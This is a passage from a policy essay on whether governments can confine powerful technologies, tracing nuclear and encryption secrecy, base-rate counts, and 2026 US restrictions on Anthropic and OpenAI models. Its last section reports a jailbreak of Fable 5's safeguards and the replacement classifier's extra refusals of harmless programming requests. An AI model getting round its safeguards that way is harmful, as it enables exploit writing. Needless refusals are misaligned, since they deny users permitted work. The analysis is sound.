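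Controls on enrichment do not fully prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes roughly two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a country with a civilian enrichment plant is already most of the way there. Plants have also become smaller, because spinning machines called centrifuges use far less space and power than the wartime methods. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a Dutch company, took centrifuge designs home, and they became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

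### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

For decades Americans outside the government mostly obeyed the secrecy rules. In 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine cut them and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop their own research on centrifuges, and Quist records that they complied.

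In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, refused to withhold an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who, without access to classified documents, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb is designed. The government sued, and Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He believed this was the first such order against a publication in American history.

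Warren did not think the article was a practical guide. A hydrogen bomb requires advanced industry and a team of skilled scientists, he wrote, and "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". But only five countries had built one in the 26 years since the first American test, and he thought the article might help a medium-sized nation avoid mistakes and become the sixth. In deciding the case, he reasoned that a mistaken ban could be corrected later, but a mistaken decision to allow publication might result in nuclear war.

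The secret was harder to protect than the court had assumed. Investigators working for lawyers in the case found detailed reports on hydrogen bombs on open shelves at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The government reclassified the reports and closed the library, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Officials also classified a letter in which government physicists had listed public sources of the supposed secret, and seven newspapers then printed the letter. Other newspapers published much of the article's content. The government dropped the case. The magazine ran the article that November, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, an account from Middle Tennessee State University.

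Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether the government may make a private person's ideas secret from birth. Quist found no other case in which the government had sued someone who refused to comply. Secrecy had depended mainly on cooperation, which a magazine that wanted to expose that secrecy had little reason to give.

### Ten states with the bomb

Secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly on the bomb for long either. Soviet spies inside the wartime project passed on its designs, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Vermeer points out that some American policymakers had expected the monopoly to last indefinitely. The stolen designs saved Soviet scientists time, but the country still had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium.

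Civilian technology also helped nuclear weapons spread. Under the 1946 law, the United States assumed that helping a country build reactors would help it build weapons. In 1954 it began to offer such help anyway, relying on inspections to prevent misuse. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in a nuclear explosion in 1974.

In the early 1960s President John F. Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have built them, and South Africa dismantled its arsenal. Under a 1968 treaty, most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States lost its monopoly on the bomb after four years, but after eighty years only governments have it. Anyone who predicts that "the government" will confine advanced AI therefore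 needs to say whether that means keeping it from the public or from rival states.

### Codes outside the agency

Before the 1970s few people outside governments and armed forces had much use for strong codes, but banks and computer networks then created civilian demand for them. The US government responded in 1977 with the Data Encryption Standard, which IBM had designed and the NSA had checked. The NSA persuaded IBM to accept only 56 bits for the key, the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt a message. Critics suspected that the agency wanted a key short enough for its own computers to find.

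A bigger change came from universities. With traditional codes, two people have to share a key before they can communicate secretly. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method that let two strangers agree on a secret key over a tapped line. The next year three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, a system in which each person has a published key and a private key. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the owner of the private key can unlock it. These public-key methods made it practical to send a credit card number to a shop that the buyer had never dealt with.

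Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, had found the same ideas between 1970 and 1974, but Britain kept them secret until 1997. The secrecy did not stop university researchers from making the same discovery, and they needed no rare material or special factory to use it.

The NSA tried to slow this research. Vermeer describes how it asked the National Science Foundation, unsuccessfully, to stop funding cryptography. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the engineers' association IEEE that a conference on the subject might violate arms export rules. The agency denied having asked him to write, but newspapers portrayed it as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings.

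### Secret patents

The government can also order inventors to keep their work secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, even if they have received no public money. The Patent Office shows defence agencies the applications that might affect national security. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent.

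A secrecy order lasts for up to a year, but the agency can ask for renewals without limit. An inventor who discloses the invention can go to prison for two years and lose any right to a patent. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and can claim compensation. The mildest type of order allows them to discuss the invention with other Americans for business purposes and to apply for patents in certain friendly countries.

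Congress allowed secrecy orders to continue without yearly renewal during a national emergency. President Truman declared one in 1950 because of the Korean War, and it outlasted the war, so orders stayed in force automatically until 1979. About 6,000 were in force in the early 2020s, most of them renewed from earlier years. That is a small number compared with the hundreds of thousands of patent applications filed in the United States each year.

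In 1978 the NSA used secrecy orders against two civilian inventions. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a device for encrypting data. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had invented a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Davida and Nicolai went to the press, and Davida's university protested. The government withdrew both orders within months.

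The law could reach those inventors because it applies to people who seek patents. The Stanford and MIT researchers had published their methods before they applied for patents. AI companies usually keep their most valuable methods secret rather than patenting them, so the Act would do little to control frontier models.

After these defeats the NSA began discussing its concerns in public, which was unusual for the agency. In 1979 it started talks with universities through the American Council on Education, and many researchers agreed to let it see papers before publication. Vermeer considers this the agency's most successful period of control, because scientists accepted that it had a legitimate interest.

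### Short keys and the Clipper chip

The government still treated encryption products as munitions. By the early 1990s it approved mass-market software for export fairly easily if the key was no longer than 40 bits.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about a trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a student in France, broke the encryption on a message from the export version of the Netscape web browser, which used a 40-bit key. It took him eight days, mostly with idle computers at his institute. The American version used a 128-bit key. Trying every 128-bit key would take 2⁸⁸ (about 300 trillion trillion) times as long as trying every 40-bit key.

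Companies disliked selling two versions of a product, and foreign competitors could offer strong encryption everywhere. The export limit also weakened security inside the United States, because it discouraged companies from building in strong encryption. Some websites still accepted the weak export codes long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

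The government tried another approach in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. The chip used an 80-bit key, far stronger than the export limit. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two federal agencies would each hold half of a key unique to each chip, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the calls. Using the chip was voluntary, and few people wanted a telephone whose encryption the government could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could defeat the escrow feature and still use the encryption. The government abandoned the chip within a few years.

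Meanwhile, encryption software was spreading without a manufacturer for the government to license. Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. In 1995 his supporters published the program's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books. People overseas could buy the book, scan its pages and run the program.

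### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, together with its source code. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that code is speech and that the licence requirement was censorship.

A federal judge agreed in 1996 that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one for Bernstein. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse licences. The court then withdrew the decision so that more judges could hear the case. Before they did, the government relaxed its rules, and the court sent the case back without a final ruling. Bernstein therefore set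 no binding precedent for the whole country, although another appeals court ruled in a similar case in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. It is unclear how far this protection would extend to AI.

The government had been relaxing its controls on encryption for several years. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. That November President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the list of dual-use goods, as he did with commercial satellites the same year. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover keys. In January 2000 the government let them sell encryption of any strength to ordinary customers in most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could also post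 free source code online if they notified the government.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the encryption controls failed because academic papers and free software spread the knowledge. But Vermeer thinks the controls probably limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption for a time, although people with a strong motive could still get it. Those were the people who worried the NSA most. Controls that delayed honest shops and banks more than spies and criminals were bad policy even while they lasted. The NSA continued its efforts after 2000, and later tried to plant hidden weaknesses in encryption standards.

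### Why one control held

Governments failed to keep the ideas secret in both cases. Someone who understands a cipher can write the program on an ordinary computer and give away copies, but building a hydrogen bomb also requires plutonium.

Officials could also separate civilian from military uses of nuclear technology, since reactor fuel does not work in a bomb. They could not do the same with encryption, because the same mathematics protects bank transfers and terrorists' emails. If the government weakened the encryption that terrorists used, it would also weaken the encryption that banks used.

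Demand also differed. Thousands of companies wanted encryption, and they lobbied and sued for it. Hardly anyone has a civilian use for a nuclear explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission carried out 27 test explosions between 1961 and 1973 to see whether bombs could dig harbours or release natural gas, but no industry resulted.

The harm that one failure could cause also mattered. Judge Warren was willing to override freedom of the press because a mistake about hydrogen bombs might kill millions of people. Judges in the encryption cases had no comparable danger to weigh. If Leicht is right that a single AI failure could be catastrophic, courts might treat AI more the way Warren treated the bomb.

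Nuclear weapons and encryption differ in all of these ways at once, so the two cases cannot settle which difference mattered most. The history of centrifuges offers some evidence, however. In the 1970s, civilian demand for bombs was still low and bombs were just as destructive, yet control weakened once states could enrich uranium with smaller equipment and portable designs. This suggests that control had depended in large part on the physical difficulty of enriching uranium.

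### What scholars take from the nuclear case

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works fall into four groups, which cover the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and safety rules within a country. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology led by private companies. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that most uses of the comparison do not depend on close similarity. People use nuclear history as a source of terms for describing rivalry and deterrence, as a warning about policies that failed, and as a way to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

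Hatz selected only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so the review cannot show how many experts think the comparison is useless. It is more useful for seeing where people who use the comparison disagree.

Studies of the nuclear precedent disagree about secrecy. One finds that Szilard's secrecy campaign had limited or ambiguous results, though it made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to. Another, by the philosopher Toby Ord, takes Soviet spying as evidence that even a project guarded as closely as Los Alamos would have rivals close behind it. Ord therefore rejects plans to leave most AI safety research until just before the most powerful systems arrive, because a secret lead would be too short to finish it. That conclusion also weakens Aschenbrenner's case for moving AI research to a guarded government site, although guards could still protect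 model weights better than most companies can.

Other researchers debate international control. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would own all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Some scholars blame the plan's failure on a mixture of Cold War tension, secrecy and domestic politics. Others stress that Soviet leaders saw it as a way to preserve American dominance, and these scholars expect a rival to reject any AI agreement that freezes one country's lead.

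Many of the works consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Belfield does. Supporters want it to set standards and check that states follow them. Sceptics reply that the real agency has struggled to enforce its rules, that software is harder to inspect than uranium, and that no disaster has united governments about AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful, arguing in one study that inspectors could reduce the difficulties to a level they have managed in nuclear arms control if they concentrate on AI chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

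The most optimistic works borrow from nuclear power stations and have little to do with bombs. Several of their proposals would require AI developers to prove that their systems are safe enough, instead of requiring the government to prove that they are dangerous. A developer that showed certain risks stayed below a preset limit could then sell its model to the public, much as a company with a licensed reactor can sell electricity to anyone.

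## What the cases show when they are counted

Either side of the argument about AI can pick a past technology that suits it, but one comparison cannot show whether that technology was typical. Forecasters try to avoid this problem by starting from a base rate, the share of similar past cases that turned out a particular way. For AI, that is the share of important new technologies that governments have controlled.

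### A count of important technologies

One researcher counted past cases to help forecast whether the US government will control the first AGI. The list has 27.5 cases from 1880 to 2023, including the automobile, the laser and the first synthetic virus. Each was a general-purpose technology, a major dual-use technology, or an ambitious goal of a serious scientific field. The US government controlled 7.7 of them, or 28 per cent.

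The researcher counted a technology as government-controlled if the government could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it. A joint project with companies or other countries could qualify, but regulating a private developer was not enough. The 7.7 includes fractions because some technologies had several developers, only some of them government-controlled. The electronic computer, for example, counts as a third of a case.

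The researcher then compared wartime with peacetime, and high-cost projects with cheaper ones. Wartime means the two world wars and the Cold War. A project is high-cost if it took a share of the economy equal to more than $1 billion today. The last column of the table gives a 95 per cent interval, roughly the range of underlying rates that fit the count.

| Group | Cases | Government-controlled | Share | 95 per cent interval |
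|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% | 15% to 47% |
| Wartime and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% | 16% to 59% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 2.33 | 19% | 6% to 48% |
| High-cost projects | 8 | 3 | 38% | 14% to 69% |
| Other projects | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% | 10% to 46% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. If p is the observed share, n the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent, the interval is

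(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.28 and n = 27.5, this gives (0.350 ± 0.182) ÷ 1.140, or 15 to 47 per cent. The count is therefore consistent with the US government controlling anywhere from one in seven important technologies to nearly half of them. Even this range is too narrow, because the formula assumes a random sample of cases.

The differences between groups could easily be due to chance. If war made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 35 and 19 per cent would appear more than a third of the time. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take more than 100 technologies in each group. The cost comparison is weaker still. If just one of the three expensive government projects had been private, the rate for high-cost projects would have been 25 per cent, almost the same as for the rest.

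The count also cannot separate the effect of war from the effect of cost, because governments paid for many of the most expensive projects to win wars. AI is expensive and has arrived during a rivalry with China, but raising the base rate once for each reason would partly count the same projects twice. The researcher's adjusted figures run from 20 per cent, if the coming decade is peaceful, to about 30 per cent, if it is a cold war or if expensive projects are given more weight. These figures are all well inside the original interval.

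FitzGerald and Parziale think invention has moved out of government hands. In the count, the government's share peaked around 1945 and otherwise showed no clear decline, but each point on the researcher's graph covered only three technologies, too few to reveal a gradual change.

### Developing a technology and keeping it

The main limit of the base rate is that it measures who developed a technology but not who kept control of it. The first synthetic virus, a poliovirus that scientists assembled in 2002, counts as fully government-controlled, even though they published their method in *Science*, where other laboratories could read it.

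A technology can end up confined in two ways. The government can develop it and keep it, or someone else can develop it and the government can later take it over and hold on to it. The base rate gives only the chance of the first step in each case, which is 28 per cent for government development and 72 per cent for development by someone else. The chance of confinement is the sum of these figures after each is multiplied by the chance that the remaining steps follow. Private companies already lead in AI, so the second route matters more, but the count does not measure how often governments take over private inventions.

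Which moment counts as the invention is also a matter of choice. The aeroplane scored zero because the Wright brothers had no government ties. One critic objected that American aircraft makers worked for the government during the Second World War. The critic added that the same scoring could never count AI as government-controlled, since the inventors of neural networks worked with little government involvement. The researcher replied that nobody knows which step towards AGI will be decisive, so it is reasonable to mix early and late stages.

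### Different groups, different answers

Bill Anderson-Samways, who had compiled most of the data for that count, later made another with Oscar Delaney. Their paper, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, sorts 35 American innovations into five overlapping groups. The government led 23 per cent of past AI developments, 40 per cent of general-purpose technologies, 57 per cent of dual-use technologies, 63 per cent of ambitious science and engineering projects, and 78 per cent of megaprojects (those costing more than 0.1 per cent of US output). A statistical model that treated all five groups as equally relevant to AI gave a 59 per cent chance of a government-led project, with a range of 21 to 88 per cent.

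That is about twice the earlier base rate, and much of the difference probably comes from the choice of cases. The earlier count included inventions from abroad, such as the automobile, which the US government could hardly have controlled. The later count left them out and added the megaprojects.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Anything belongs to many groups, each group may have a different rate, and counting cannot settle which group to use. The think tank CNAS has compared AI with technologies from different groups. Its *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) grouped AI with electricity and the combustion engine, as Horowitz had, rather than with nuclear weapons. A later summary on the CNAS page *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* opens by comparing AI's effect on geopolitics with that of nuclear weapons in the twentieth century.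 Both comparisons could be true, since a technology can spread like electricity and still upset the balance of power, but they point to opposite forecasts about public access.

General-purpose technologies spread across the economy by definition, so the group excludes any technology that stays confined. Predicting that AI will spread because it belongs to this group is therefore circular. The comparison with weapons can also mislead, because people think of nuclear weapons more readily than rifles, which Americans can buy in shops.

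Anderson-Samways and Delaney also asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy to estimate the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster. The question assumed that an American developer would build the system by 2035. The estimates averaged 34 per cent and ranged from 11 to 61. The forecasters averaged 28 per cent and the experts 40. Eight of the eleven raised their estimates because of the historical data, but few changed them much.

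On average, participants put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46 per cent if the government led the project. Multiplying this by their average estimate for a government-led project gives about a 16 per cent chance of such control. The forecast counted a project as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model. Washington's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 would not have counted, though they affected who could use the models far more directly than a government-led project that later shared its results would.

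### Eleven technologies over thirty years

Seeing who kept control of a technology requires scoring it at several dates. The table places eleven technologies on the scale from exclusive military control to no special rules. The scores describe who could operate each technology in the United States, and the last column describes what the public could do with it.

| Technology and starting date | At the start | About 10 years later | About 30 years later | Public use after about 30 years |
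|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply, 1882 | Licensing | Licensing | Licensing | Buy power where the lines ran |
| Radio, 1896 | No special rules | No special rules | Licensing | Listen freely |
| Television, 1927 | Licensing | Licensing | Licensing | Watch freely |
| Nuclear reactors, 1942 | Exclusive military control | State monopoly | Licensing | Buy the electricity |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Exclusive military control | State monopoly | State monopoly | None |
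| Electronic computers, 1945 | Exclusive military control | Export control | Export control | Buy and use them |
| Satellite launches, 1958 | Exclusive military control | State monopoly | Licensing | Buy a launch |
| Satellite photographs, 1960 | State monopoly | State monopoly | Licensing | Buy all but the sharpest |
| ARPANET and the internet, 1969 | State monopoly | State monopoly | No special rules | Use it freely |
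| Public-key encryption, 1976 | Export control | Export control | Export control, mostly waived | Use it freely |
| GPS, 1978 | Exclusive military control | Exclusive military control | Exclusive military control | Use the civilian signal freely |

Seven of the eleven cases began under state control. The state still controlled six of them after ten years, but only nuclear weapons and GPS after thirty. By then anyone could use GPS, and only nuclear weapons were closed to the public.

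The ten-year scores are the more worrying for people who expect AI to reach everyone. Governments usually released the technologies they had developed, but often took 20 years or more. If AI advances as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, even a ten-year restriction could cover the whole period in which the strongest models decide wars or make fortunes.

AI has more in common with electricity, radio, television and public-key encryption, which people outside the government developed. None of the four was in state hands at any of the three dates. That is mildly reassuring, but four cases are very few. Even if half of all such technologies ended up in state hands, there would be a one in sixteen chance that none of these four did.

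The scores also depend on several judgements:

- **The starting date.** The radio row gives no sign that the Navy took over the industry, because the seizure fell between the scoring dates of 1906 and 1926. Someone who dated modern radio from 1908, when Lee de Forest patented an improved vacuum tube, would score it as under exclusive military control ten years later.
- **The country.** Britain and France nationalised electricity, and in South Africa television would have scored as a total ban for its first decades.
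- **The boundaries of the technology.** ARPANET belonged to the Defense Department, but a private company, Telenet, was selling a similar network service by 1975. A row for computer networks in general would look much less like a state monopoly.
- **The version.** After 30 years the state still reserved the sharpest satellite photographs, the most precise GPS signal, and the missiles that are close relatives of satellite launchers. If the table scored only the most sensitive version of each technology, the number of confined technologies would rise from one to four.

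The last judgement matters most for AI. The satellite and GPS cases offer some support for the view that the public will get good AI while the state keeps the best.

### Cases that nobody can count

Lists of important technologies leave out any that are still secret. A historian making a list in 1970 would have missed Colossus, and one writing before 1997 would have credited public-key encryption to universities alone. If other technologies are still hidden today, every count understates how well governments can confine them.

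Confinement can also stop a technology from becoming important enough to list. A method that the government classifies from the start attracts no companies or customers and appears in no textbooks. The list of 27.5 technologies even omits the F-35 stealth fighter, which is publicly known but which only armed forces may fly.

The lists also leave out failed projects, so they show the government's share of successes but not how often its projects succeed. Between 1946 and 1961, for example, the US government spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber, and no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power. Anyone who uses the lists to predict that a government AI project would reach AGI should allow for such failures.

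### Close study of a few cases

Another approach is to study a few cases closely, as Vermeer did with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them partly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI and partly because they differ from one another. He compared them on four traits: whether the technology posed security or safety risks, was dual-use, was hard for newcomers to develop, and depended on physical things that governments could control. Nuclear technology had all four. Encryption posed risks and was dual-use, but newcomers could develop it easily and it did not depend on anything physical that governments could control.

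Genetic engineering is the case in which scientists restrained themselves. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Many feared that an altered microbe might cause cancer, so they paused certain experiments. In 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under safety rules. The consensus later weakened. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first babies with edited genes. He had broken his country's regulations and went to prison.

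Vermeer did not count genetic engineering as dual-use, though he noted that he was describing policy at the time of Asilomar. Soviet scientists attended the conference and joined the consensus, but their government was then building a secret programme that went on to use genetic engineering in biological weapons. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Someone deciding in 1980 whether the technology was dual-use would have got it wrong even if they had applied the method correctly.

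Vermeer concluded that the right model depends on how AI develops:

- If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical things that governments can track, nuclear controls offer a model.
- If the risks are small, governments can leave most of the rules to private bodies, as they did with the internet.
- If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, the partnerships between scientists and public bodies in genetic engineering are a better guide than the export controls on encryption.

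He thought AI had something in common with all four technologies but closely matched none of them, and he quoted a warning that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half".

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan had used a similar method in the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a Harvard study from 2017. They chose nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology because each had transformed military affairs. They recommended that the government support peaceful uses of AI while preserving America's lead and managing catastrophic risks, even though their choice of cases might seem to favour confinement. They thought governments had to both promote and restrain commercial activity. Their example of too little restraint was the Nene jet engine, which Britain sold to the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Soviet engineers copied it for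 the MiG-15, a fighter flown against Western pilots in Korea.

Allen and Chan predicted that governments would consider measures for AI perhaps as radical as those of the early nuclear age. They also thought nobody could stop armies from expanding their use of AI. An 1899 treaty banned attacks from the air, but states had abandoned it by the First World War.

The two studies share much of their material but answer different questions. Vermeer asked how to govern a risky technology, and Allen and Chan asked how the United States could stay ahead and stay safe. Neither method can show how likely confinement is. Four yes-or-no traits make 16 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them, so nobody can tell from the cases which trait made the difference. Studying cases closely does show how a control worked or failed, which counting them does not.

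A count of who controlled each technology would also miss some outcomes, such as a government giving a technology up. The Belfer Center study describes how the United States developed biological weapons aggressively, then gave them up as they became cheaper and simpler to make. A cheap weapon helps weak enemies more than it helps a country that already has nuclear arms. If the most dangerous kinds of AI also become cheap, a powerful government might prefer that nobody have them, including its own armed forces.

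## How governments now restrict the strongest AI models

The US government first took a leading AI model away from the public in June 2026, too recently for any historical count to include it. AI companies had begun withholding their most dangerous models two months earlier, so officials started with a system of vetted users that the companies had built.

### The companies go first

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not put its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

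Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws in it before attackers had similar tools. It hoped to sell equally strong models to everyone once it had better safeguards. By 2 June the first participants had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

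A week after the first announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can search a program for flaws without its source code. OpenAI first gave access to vetted security companies and researchers, but planned to verify thousands of individuals for its wider programme. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company doubted that it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". By the end of June, the US government had something very close to central control over who could use OpenAI's next model.

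### A voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the NSA would use the results to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". Its developer could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials would select together.

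The government would therefore get a model first, the partners second and the public last. Trump set no limit on how long the partners could have a model to themselves, but he ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

Trump wanted civilians to have the strongest models too. He told agencies to help the operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get covered models where appropriate. Three days later he signed a separate national security memorandum. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directed security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

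### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, but released Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to Glasswing members. In April Anthropic had decided that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company changed its position in less than three months.

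Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its own researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the next day, Friday 12 June, using sources on both sides. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a company source, they gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat that they did not describe.

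Anthropic kept the models running, and at 5.21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter. Anthropic needed an individual licence before it could give any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

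Lutnick had not forbidden Americans to use the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality as requests came in, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department can impose such a requirement by writing confidentially to a single company. Lawyers dispute, however, whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server has received an export. The department didn't need a vote in Congress because it used a power Congress had already granted, as the Navy did in 1917.

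The department's earlier controls on supercomputers and encryption had not restricted American buyers, but an online service with hundreds of millions of users can exempt Americans only if it knows which users are American. AI companies now have a reason to start checking citizenship. If they do, a future order could cut off foreigners without inconveniencing American voters, and officials would probably find such an order easier to issue.

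Foreign users had already lost a tool they relied on. In Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon*, British MP Al Carns says that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Several European politicians took the episode as proof that their countries needed their own AI models.

### Two accounts of the shutdown

The administration blamed Anthropic. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, Amodei had refused, and the government had then acted reluctantly. Sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* add that officials had told the company its release would be the first test of the new executive order.

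Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. A source close to the company told Axios that it had notified the government of the release date several times and that nobody had objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws, which defenders do every day.

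Anthropic later repeated the Amazon researchers' work with other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. The researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write such code too.

Anthropic was testing its own product to defend itself, so these results need outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her and thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testers considered its safeguards extremely strong. The government has not published any technical evidence for its side, and the public evidence indicates that the jailbreak was minor.

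The officials have a better argument about whether a fix was possible. Within 18 days Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. But nobody could have trained it in 90 minutes, so the only way to meet that deadline was to withdraw the product.

Leicht had argued that companies can never give officials certainty, and Anthropic agreed that probably no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks. If every jailbreak justified a withdrawal, companies could not sell any frontier model. Officials did not apply that rule. One told Axios that the other models on sale were below Mythos's level, and that any model that reached it would have to go through the administration until the government's defences were stronger.

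Personal relations also mattered. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over the terms of its military contracts. A rocket company could not get a launch licence by changing its attitude, but in Axios' *"They screwed us"* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggests that a change of attitude might be enough if perfect safeguards proved impossible, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

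Others thought Anthropic had invited the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. If companies draw that lesson, they may tell officials less about what their next models can do.

### Access returns in stages

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign employees, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the list at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies.

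For the next four days, state-approved users had access to Mythos 5, but the public had access to neither version. This would have been confinement if it had lasted longer. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. Its new classifier refused harmless requests about ordinary programming more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power.

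By then the administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, a model with abilities similar to those of Mythos. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI began the release on 26 June with about 20 organisations.

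Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing the partners. According to OpenAI's statement, which Combs (2026) quotes in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, the company had merely "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government had to clear customers first.

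After more testing, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. When reporters described this as a green light, a White House official objected in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was legally correct. But OpenAI had said openly that it disliked the staggered release, and few companies would have treated the request as optional when the same government had just taken a competitor's best product off the market.

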